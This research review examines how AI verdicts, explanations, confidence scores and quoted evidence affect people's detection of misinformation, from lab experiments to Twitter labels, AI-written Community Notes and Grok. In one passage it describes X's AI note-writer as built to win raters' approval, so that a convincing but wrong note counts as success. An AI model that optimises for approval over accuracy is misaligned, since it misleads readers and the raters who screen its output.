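The chart raised correct judgments of false headlines from 70% to 78% and left those of true headlines almost unchanged. But every false headline had a warning and no true one did, so anyone who followed the warnings would have been right every time. The experiment therefore can't show whether people judged the warnings more carefully or just obeyed them more often.

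Two other experiments have the same limitation, because the AI in both was always right. Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019), in *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, had 654 people rate the reliability of articles from 1 to 10. Unreliable articles got an average of 5.01 without help, 4.79 with an AI's estimate, and 3.84 when the AI also highlighted the features of the text behind its estimate. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 Americans which headlines they would share. Warnings from an imaginary system, which was right by design, made people's choices more discerning. An explanation of how the system worked seemed to help a little more, again without raising trust.

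In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a real classifier that was right about 74% of the time. People went through a queue of stories, sharing, reporting or skipping each one. Some could see which words, sentences and related articles had most influenced the classifier. According to the researchers, these explanations helped people adjust their trust to the classifier's limits but did not improve their performance on the task.

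*Beyond AI advice* also examined 16 kinds of explained advice in other fields (skin cancer, product reviews and fake hotel reviews), covering about 50,000 decisions. The explanations had no consistent effect on how well people told right advice from wrong.

An explanation can instead lead people to accept almost any answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The acceptance rates and d′ in this table come from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

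| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |

People with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with paragraphs. But the groups hardly differed in d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept an answer. Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, which was 81% with explanations and 83% with paragraphs. The size of that difference depends on how many answers were right. If half had been wrong and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with paragraphs.

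### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to show people what the software found and leave the conclusion to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Of ten groups of about 72 people each, nine saw different parts or arrangements of this output and one had no help. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

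People who saw the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on about 85% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only search results and quotations were the only group to do significantly better when the checker was right without doing worse when it was wrong. They were right on 79.3% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help, and on 64.0% of the sentences it had misjudged, compared with 61.5%.

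The signal detection measure d′, which here reflects how well readers told the checker's right verdicts from its wrong ones, rose from about 0.85 to 1.2, although this group never saw a verdict. One likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and useful even when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from it, so a reader who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer.

The evidence for this remedy is promising but not strong. The researchers compared nine kinds of help, so one of them could easily have produced the overall improvement by chance (p = 0.023). A later group of 264 people with the same help did slightly better still, but the researchers did not test a group without help at the same time. When they repeated the comparison after many of the raters had gained practice, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and the quotations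 no longer made a difference. Showing people the checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and let every participant open two evidence documents. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or to "do more research". Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The published averages give a d′ of about 1.0 in all three groups, so neither kind of explanation made people better at spotting wrong verdicts.

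That d′ is more than twice the average in *Beyond AI advice*, but the two aren't comparable, because Warren and colleagues counted every claim, including those on which a person would have agreed with the AI anyway, and people who rejected a verdict didn't have to give their own answer. Everyone had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much having it helped. It does suggest that explanations partly replace checking. People without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people with one (55% to 57%).

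Withholding the verdict can also make readers less accurate. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues gave 99 people two chatbots to help them judge social media posts. One opened by saying whether the post contained misinformation, and the other only offered to help evaluate it. People were right 82% of the time with the first and 76% with the second. The study didn't vary how often the verdicts were right, so it doesn't show what happens when a verdict is wrong. But people sent the second chatbot only 1.3 messages per post on average, and a system that leaves the conclusion to readers does little for those who hardly ask it for evidence.

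A system can also present more than one possible answer. In Jain's experiment, people who saw arguments for opposite verdicts did no better or worse than people without help, whether the checker was right or wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people hard questions on which a model had little confidence, and showed them its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. People mainly adopted the model's right answers and did not get much better at catching its errors. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

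### Stating how sure the classifier is

A confidence score could help readers decide which verdicts to doubt if it separates right answers from wrong ones well, as the better versions in *Beyond Accuracy* do. But readers can't easily tell whether a score does this, and they respond to it anyway. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the AI was right equally often when it was very certain and when it was not. People still used 63% of its verdicts when the stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. That habit would have helped them if the AI's certainty had tracked its accuracy.

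Even an informative score may not stop people from following a bad verdict. In Jain's experiment, the AI checker's scores were fairly good estimates of its chance of being right, and the researchers explained them to the raters. For the 280 hardest sentences, every score was 62% or lower, while people without help were right 69% of the time. People who saw the verdict and its low score would have done better on average to rely on their own judgment. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. The group that saw the verdict without a score also did worse, but not significantly, so it isn't clear that adding the score did harm.

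Stating the classifier's overall accuracy is even less useful, because the figure is the same for every story. It can change how willing readers are to follow warnings, but it doesn't help them identify which ones are wrong. When Seo and colleagues added "97% Accuracy" to their machine-learning warning, sensitivity was 1.34, compared with 1.17 without warnings, a difference that could be due to chance. Describing a system as reliable or unreliable, as Seo and colleagues did in 2024, has the same limitation.

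### Judging separately

*Beyond AI advice* proposes hiding the AI's verdict from people. A person and the AI judge the same item independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's verdict, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person only has to judge the disputed items.

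The researchers simulated this procedure using answers that people in earlier experiments had given without AI advice. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It was also more accurate than giving advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. In the three where it did worse, people were judging hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own, so their tie-breaking was little better than chance.

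The procedure doesn't help anyone notice the AI's errors. It was 10.4 points more accurate than people advised by the AI when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

| When the AI disagreed with the first answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |
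| A second person broke the tie | 71% | 53% | 0.5 |

The second person was hardly better than an advised person at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The procedure mainly overcomes people's reluctance to change their minds, since someone who hasn't yet answered has no earlier answer to defend. The 53% also suggests that the AI tended to make mistakes on items people found hard.

The comparison somewhat favors the procedure, which uses more human work than advice does. After one person had judged every item, a second had to judge a share of them, ranging from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews. *Beyond AI advice* doesn't test what would happen if advised people also got a second opinion on disputed items.

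The benefit of separate judgment depends on how accurate the people are. If all errors were independent and the classifier were right 70% of the time, separate judgment with people who are right 60% of the time would reach 69.6% accuracy. That is better than the 65.9% for an advised reader but no better than the classifier alone. With people who are right 80% of the time, separate judgment would reach 86.4%, compared with 80.0% for a person who takes advice as people did in the ten datasets.

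Asking people only about the items on which the AI's confidence is low takes fewer human judgments. Jain and colleagues used their AI checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several people for the remaining 15% of sentences. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone, and reached 91.3% when the people also saw the checker's quotations. Each of the harder sentences needed about five people, which averages less than one human judgment per sentence over the full set.

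This works only if people judge the AI's low-confidence items better than the AI does. Xu and colleagues tried it on 1,586 questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects, and gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. The model was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which left little for people to correct.

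### A news feed or a reviewer's desk

People scrolling through a feed spend seconds on a story, and most of these remedies take longer. With the fastest help in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people still needed 25 seconds per answer. Jain's raters spent about four minutes on each sentence, and Warren's participants had up to five minutes per claim. Participants in all three studies were paid to check facts, which few people do while reading the news.

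The best way to help feed readers notice a wrong warning is probably to put a short quotation from a reliable report beside it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to an AI's sources. In their own experiment, where the documents were on the same page, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Feed readers would surely open fewer, but they could read a one-sentence quotation without opening anything. No experiment in this report has tested such a quotation on people who were just browsing, and adding it to a verdict could encourage overreliance, as happened when Jain's raters saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts together. Leaving out the verdict would avoid that, but readers who ignored the quotation would then get no help.

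A chart like the one Seo and colleagues used is also quick to read. It may persuade people to follow correct warnings, but there is no good evidence that it helps them reject wrong ones. Asking readers to judge a story before they see the label would slow them down, and made little difference to final accuracy in Lu's experiments.

A platform can show a warning only when the classifier's confidence is very high, which amounts to raising the cut-off and requires nothing of readers. Readers then see fewer wrong warnings, but they don't get better at noticing the ones that remain.

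Separate judgment is practical only for paid reviewers, who could decide which warnings a platform shows. Quotations and passages also suit them better than finished explanations, at least while they are new to the work. *Beyond AI advice* suggests having the most skilled reviewers break ties, since they would then see only the disputed items. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties than when they took the AI's advice. They did about one point worse than with the AI's advice when the tie-breaker was as inaccurate as they were.

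## What is known outside the laboratory and over time?

People in the experiments on news knew their task was to judge whether stories were true, and most finished in one sitting. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has another purpose and may see the same classifier's labels for months. Tafur and Sarkar placed mistakes at random, but software that matches words or learns from past stories tends to go wrong on the same kind of story. Depending on the topics they follow, readers might therefore see mostly wrong labels or no wrong ones.

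### A month of help from a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged four pictures with headlines, two real and two fake, then discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

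The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer and, before the study, removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong. The study therefore shows what happens over a month with an AI that is almost always right, but not whether people learn to resist one that makes mistakes.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right one kept it in 99%. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone afterward was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may make people worse at detecting misinformation in the long term.

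Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy, because no comparison group did the same sessions without a chatbot. Such a group might have got worse too, since people may put less effort into the end of a 40-minute session when they have already done two like it. The researchers also spread their items across the three sessions, so the fakes in the last session may have been harder to spot. They acknowledge that a group without AI would help to show why accuracy fell.

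Participants' answers at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on these answers was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7), which is consistent with either no loss of skill or a large one. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness, or a brief dependence on the AI just after using it, explains part of the bigger drop.

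Nearly all of the bigger drop came from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 26 points over the month. Accuracy on real items fell by about three points, a drop that could be due to chance. A shift in criterion alone would not produce this pattern, because people who call fewer items fake should get more of the real ones right. Participants became worse at telling real from fake at the end of a session, but the study can't show why.

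Participants' unaided accuracy showed no clear improvement at any point, which gives some reason to doubt that people learn to spot fakes by watching an AI do it. How the chatbot helped may matter. When it asked more guiding questions, people tended to do better alone afterward (a correlation of 0.29) and, if anything, worse while they were using it. But the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, enough for one or two correlations of that size to appear by chance.

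### Labels triggered by keywords

In 2020, Twitter put labels on tweets that seemed to connect COVID-19 to 5G mobile networks. Gizmodo (2020) reported that in June, users noticed the label on tweets that mentioned "5G," "oxygen" and "frequency," whatever the tweets were about. The label linked to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus." As a game, one user invited others to post about running short of oxygen while scuba diving to see whether the label would appear. Twitter apologized and said it was working to improve its labeling, according to Fox Business' *Twitter apologizes for adding coronavirus fact-check labels to tweets that weren't misleading*.

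Mistakes like these probably didn't change many beliefs, since a reader can see that a tweet about scuba diving has nothing to do with 5G. They are more likely to make readers pay less attention to correct labels. In Dixon's gauge experiment, an aid that gave frequent false alarms made people slow to respond to its true ones. Readers who have seen a mistaken label on a scuba diving tweet may similarly pay less attention to the label on a tweet that does promote a conspiracy theory.

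Audits of platform labels are rare and small, but one found many mistakes. *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022) reviewed 222 TikTok videos to check the platform's pandemic labels. The researchers judged that 83 videos had a label but contained no misinformation or other harmful content, and that 17 should have had a label but didn't. By that standard, TikTok made the right choice on 55% of the videos.

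The 83 videos that were labeled unnecessarily are 37% of the whole sample, which includes videos without labels. A later paper, *LAMBRETTA* (2022), incorrectly cites the figure as 37% of labeled videos. The share of labeled videos that didn't need a label must be higher. If about half the sample had labels, as in the researchers' full collection, that share was roughly three quarters.

These labels were milder than the ones in most experiments, however. "Learn the facts about COVID-19" is not a claim that a video is false, so it should cast less doubt on a true video than Tafur and Sarkar's "fake" label did. The main problem may be that the labels were too common to help viewers much in telling false videos from true ones. More than 97% of videos under hashtags such as #coronavirus had one. *LAMBRETTA* also warns of alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

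Platforms also missed copies of claims that they had labeled elsewhere. *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of Twitter's labels around the 2020 US election, found unlabeled videos that contained the same information as labeled tweets. It also found similar gaps between languages, and one label that Twitter had added by mistake, probably automatically. Someone who saw both versions of a claim could reasonably have thought the unlabeled video was more reliable.

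*LAMBRETTA* describes software meant to find tweets that labeling has missed. It chose search terms for 900 claims and found 2,042,173 more tweets that might need a label. This would leave fewer falsehoods without a label, but a badly chosen term could put thousands of wrong labels on one subject at once, as Twitter's did with tweets about oxygen.

There is less evidence of how labels affected users. According to *LAMBRETTA*, Twitter reported that labels in late 2021 reduced replies by 13%, retweets by 10% and likes by 15%. The company's own figures combine all labeled tweets, so they don't show whether wrong labels reduced the spread of true tweets as much as correct labels reduced the spread of false ones. They also don't show whether people believed the tweets less.

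### AI-written Community Notes

Platforms have since moved away from labels based on professional fact-checks. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and came to depend on Community Notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own version of Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

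Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day that autumn. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of such notes, according to the news site Indicator (2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one system built by X's own Community Notes team wrote 52% in June.

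A note still appears under a post only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who have usually disagreed with one another. People therefore screen AI-written notes before they reach readers, which was not the case with Twitter's keyword labels. How well this works depends on whether raters notice when a note is wrong.

Raters like AI-written fact-checking notes at least as much as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. Raters on the left and right also preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Raters' tags suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

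Even so, X displayed only 13% of these AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, since AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. By contrast, *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study of the first seven months by the think tank R Street, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes, more than double the rate for human notes. But R Street compared all notes on the platform, and people can write notes on any post, while X steers AI writers toward posts where many users have requested one.

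None of these figures measures accuracy. X's own writer is built to win raters' approval. Its developers trained one of its two language models on notes that people had found helpful, and a second model discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once a note has three ratings, the system checks every minute whether to delete it. Another stage compares a note's sources with the pictures or video in the post, which should catch some factual mistakes. But if raters find a wrong note convincing, the system counts it as a success and may learn from it.

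Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study came out before X allowed AI to write notes, and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. Li and Bakker's AI had one of its largest advantages on health and medicine, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. When one system writes half of all displayed notes, the platform's notes overall will also be weaker on any topic that system handles badly.

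### When raters are the safeguard

CJR describes several wrong AI notes that raters kept from appearing. One said that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended, apparently because the AI lacked information about his second term. Another said that MSNBC's October 2025 video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never displayed that note to the public, but users who could see the draft shared screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI account eventually corrected the error.

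Raters can also keep correct notes from appearing. In June 2026, a rumor spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. The Associated Press feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, including 13 written entirely by AI. X displayed none of them, although the posts had about 25 million views in total.

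Most of the correct notes had plenty of ratings, but raters who usually disagree did not agree on them. DiResta argues that the system works well for scams and out-of-context videos, which no political group has a reason to defend, but that a group determined to believe a false claim can effectively veto its correction. Requiring agreement therefore works like a high cut-off in a classifier, and the falsehoods it misses are concentrated on the most divisive subjects.

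In the same episode, an AI tool that drafts notes for people to edit at first mistakenly confirmed that results showed a batch with no votes for Pratt, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. News sites had shown that for a minute, and the tool had checked whether the screenshot was real instead of whether the claim was true. It changed the note as better information appeared, but a rater who followed the citations early on might well have approved the first version.

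### Asking Grok

X users can also ask a chatbot instead of relying on the notes. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand first counted 1,671,841 English-language requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 to check posts. A later version of their paper gives 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

These users differ from participants in most experiments, and from people who see a warning while scrolling, because they already doubt a post, or at least wonder about it, and have chosen to ask. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that X showed the median reply only 44 times. A wrong answer from Grok therefore usually misleads far fewer people than a wrong note under a popular post, though there are many more answers than notes.

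It can be hard to establish whether an answer is wrong. In the first version of their paper, Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok's rating matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The later version used 188 posts and found almost no gap. Grok-3 matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time.

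Grok-3's ratings were thus nearly as close to a professional's as another professional's would have been, but the professionals disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten. Many of these disagreements may be matters of degree. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and one rated a post true while the other rated it false only 13.6% of the time. Most laboratory experiments use stories that are clearly true or clearly false, so a label on them is clearly right or wrong, which is not the case for many of the posts people ask about.

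Readers also get little help checking the answer. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

Grok's mistakes probably cluster in the first hours of a news event. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its problems during a conflict that led people to post large amounts of recycled and AI-generated footage. DiResta explains that new stories are hard because a chatbot that searches recent posts finds whatever is circulating, which may be the rumor itself. Grok at first called the Los Angeles result anomalous, while allowing that the data might be incomplete. It rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online.

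Yet Grok has the least competition soon after a post appears, because Community Notes are slow to arrive. In Bobek's sample, the median displayed note came 21 hours after the post.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, where people can choose which chatbot to ask, those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Readers who choose a chatbot they already trust may follow its mistakes more readily than people assigned one by a researcher, though the survey didn't test this.

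Over time, chatbots could also weaken the human checking that might catch their mistakes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X, in a working paper that Indicator (2026) described in an earlier article. In the three months after the launch, users wrote, requested and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes at X could explain the shortfall, and three months is a short period for judging a trend.

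Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a displayed note, after adjusting for differences such as popularity. But every post in their sample had at least one question to Grok, so they couldn't compare posts with and without one. Since then, AI writers have more than made up the loss in displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. People's work is increasingly to rate notes rather than research them.

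### Professional fact-checkers

Professionals, unlike ordinary readers, have time to check, and their tools often leave the verdict to them. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools for claims about statistics. StatCheck finds relevant databases for journalists, who then do the checking. Scrutinizer, which proposes database queries for experts to approve or correct, cut checking time by more than half. The time saved doesn't show whether the experts noticed when a proposed query was wrong, because approving every query without looking would also save time.

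Thinh and colleagues' own experiment gave 22 ordinary readers something like a professional's resources. To check statistical claims in an article, they had the underlying data and could use an automatic verdict, a chatbot, a searchable table or a chart builder. Some took the AI's answer first and then confirmed it by hand, some started with the data and used the AI as a supplement, and others did both side by side. They checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools gave the same result and fell when its answers were inconsistent.

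That is a reasonable way to check, as long as the tools can fail independently. If a chatbot and an automatic checker use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The experiment was exploratory and had too few participants to measure how often this kind of checking catches an AI's mistakes.

Expertise would probably only partly protect fact-checkers from automation bias, since even experienced radiologists and pilots followed wrong automated advice. The bias would be harder to measure in fact-checkers. Researchers can check a radiologist's answer against a biopsy, but the fact-checkers whom Renault and colleagues hired often disagreed about the same post. A fact-checker who accepts a tool's disputed verdict has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.
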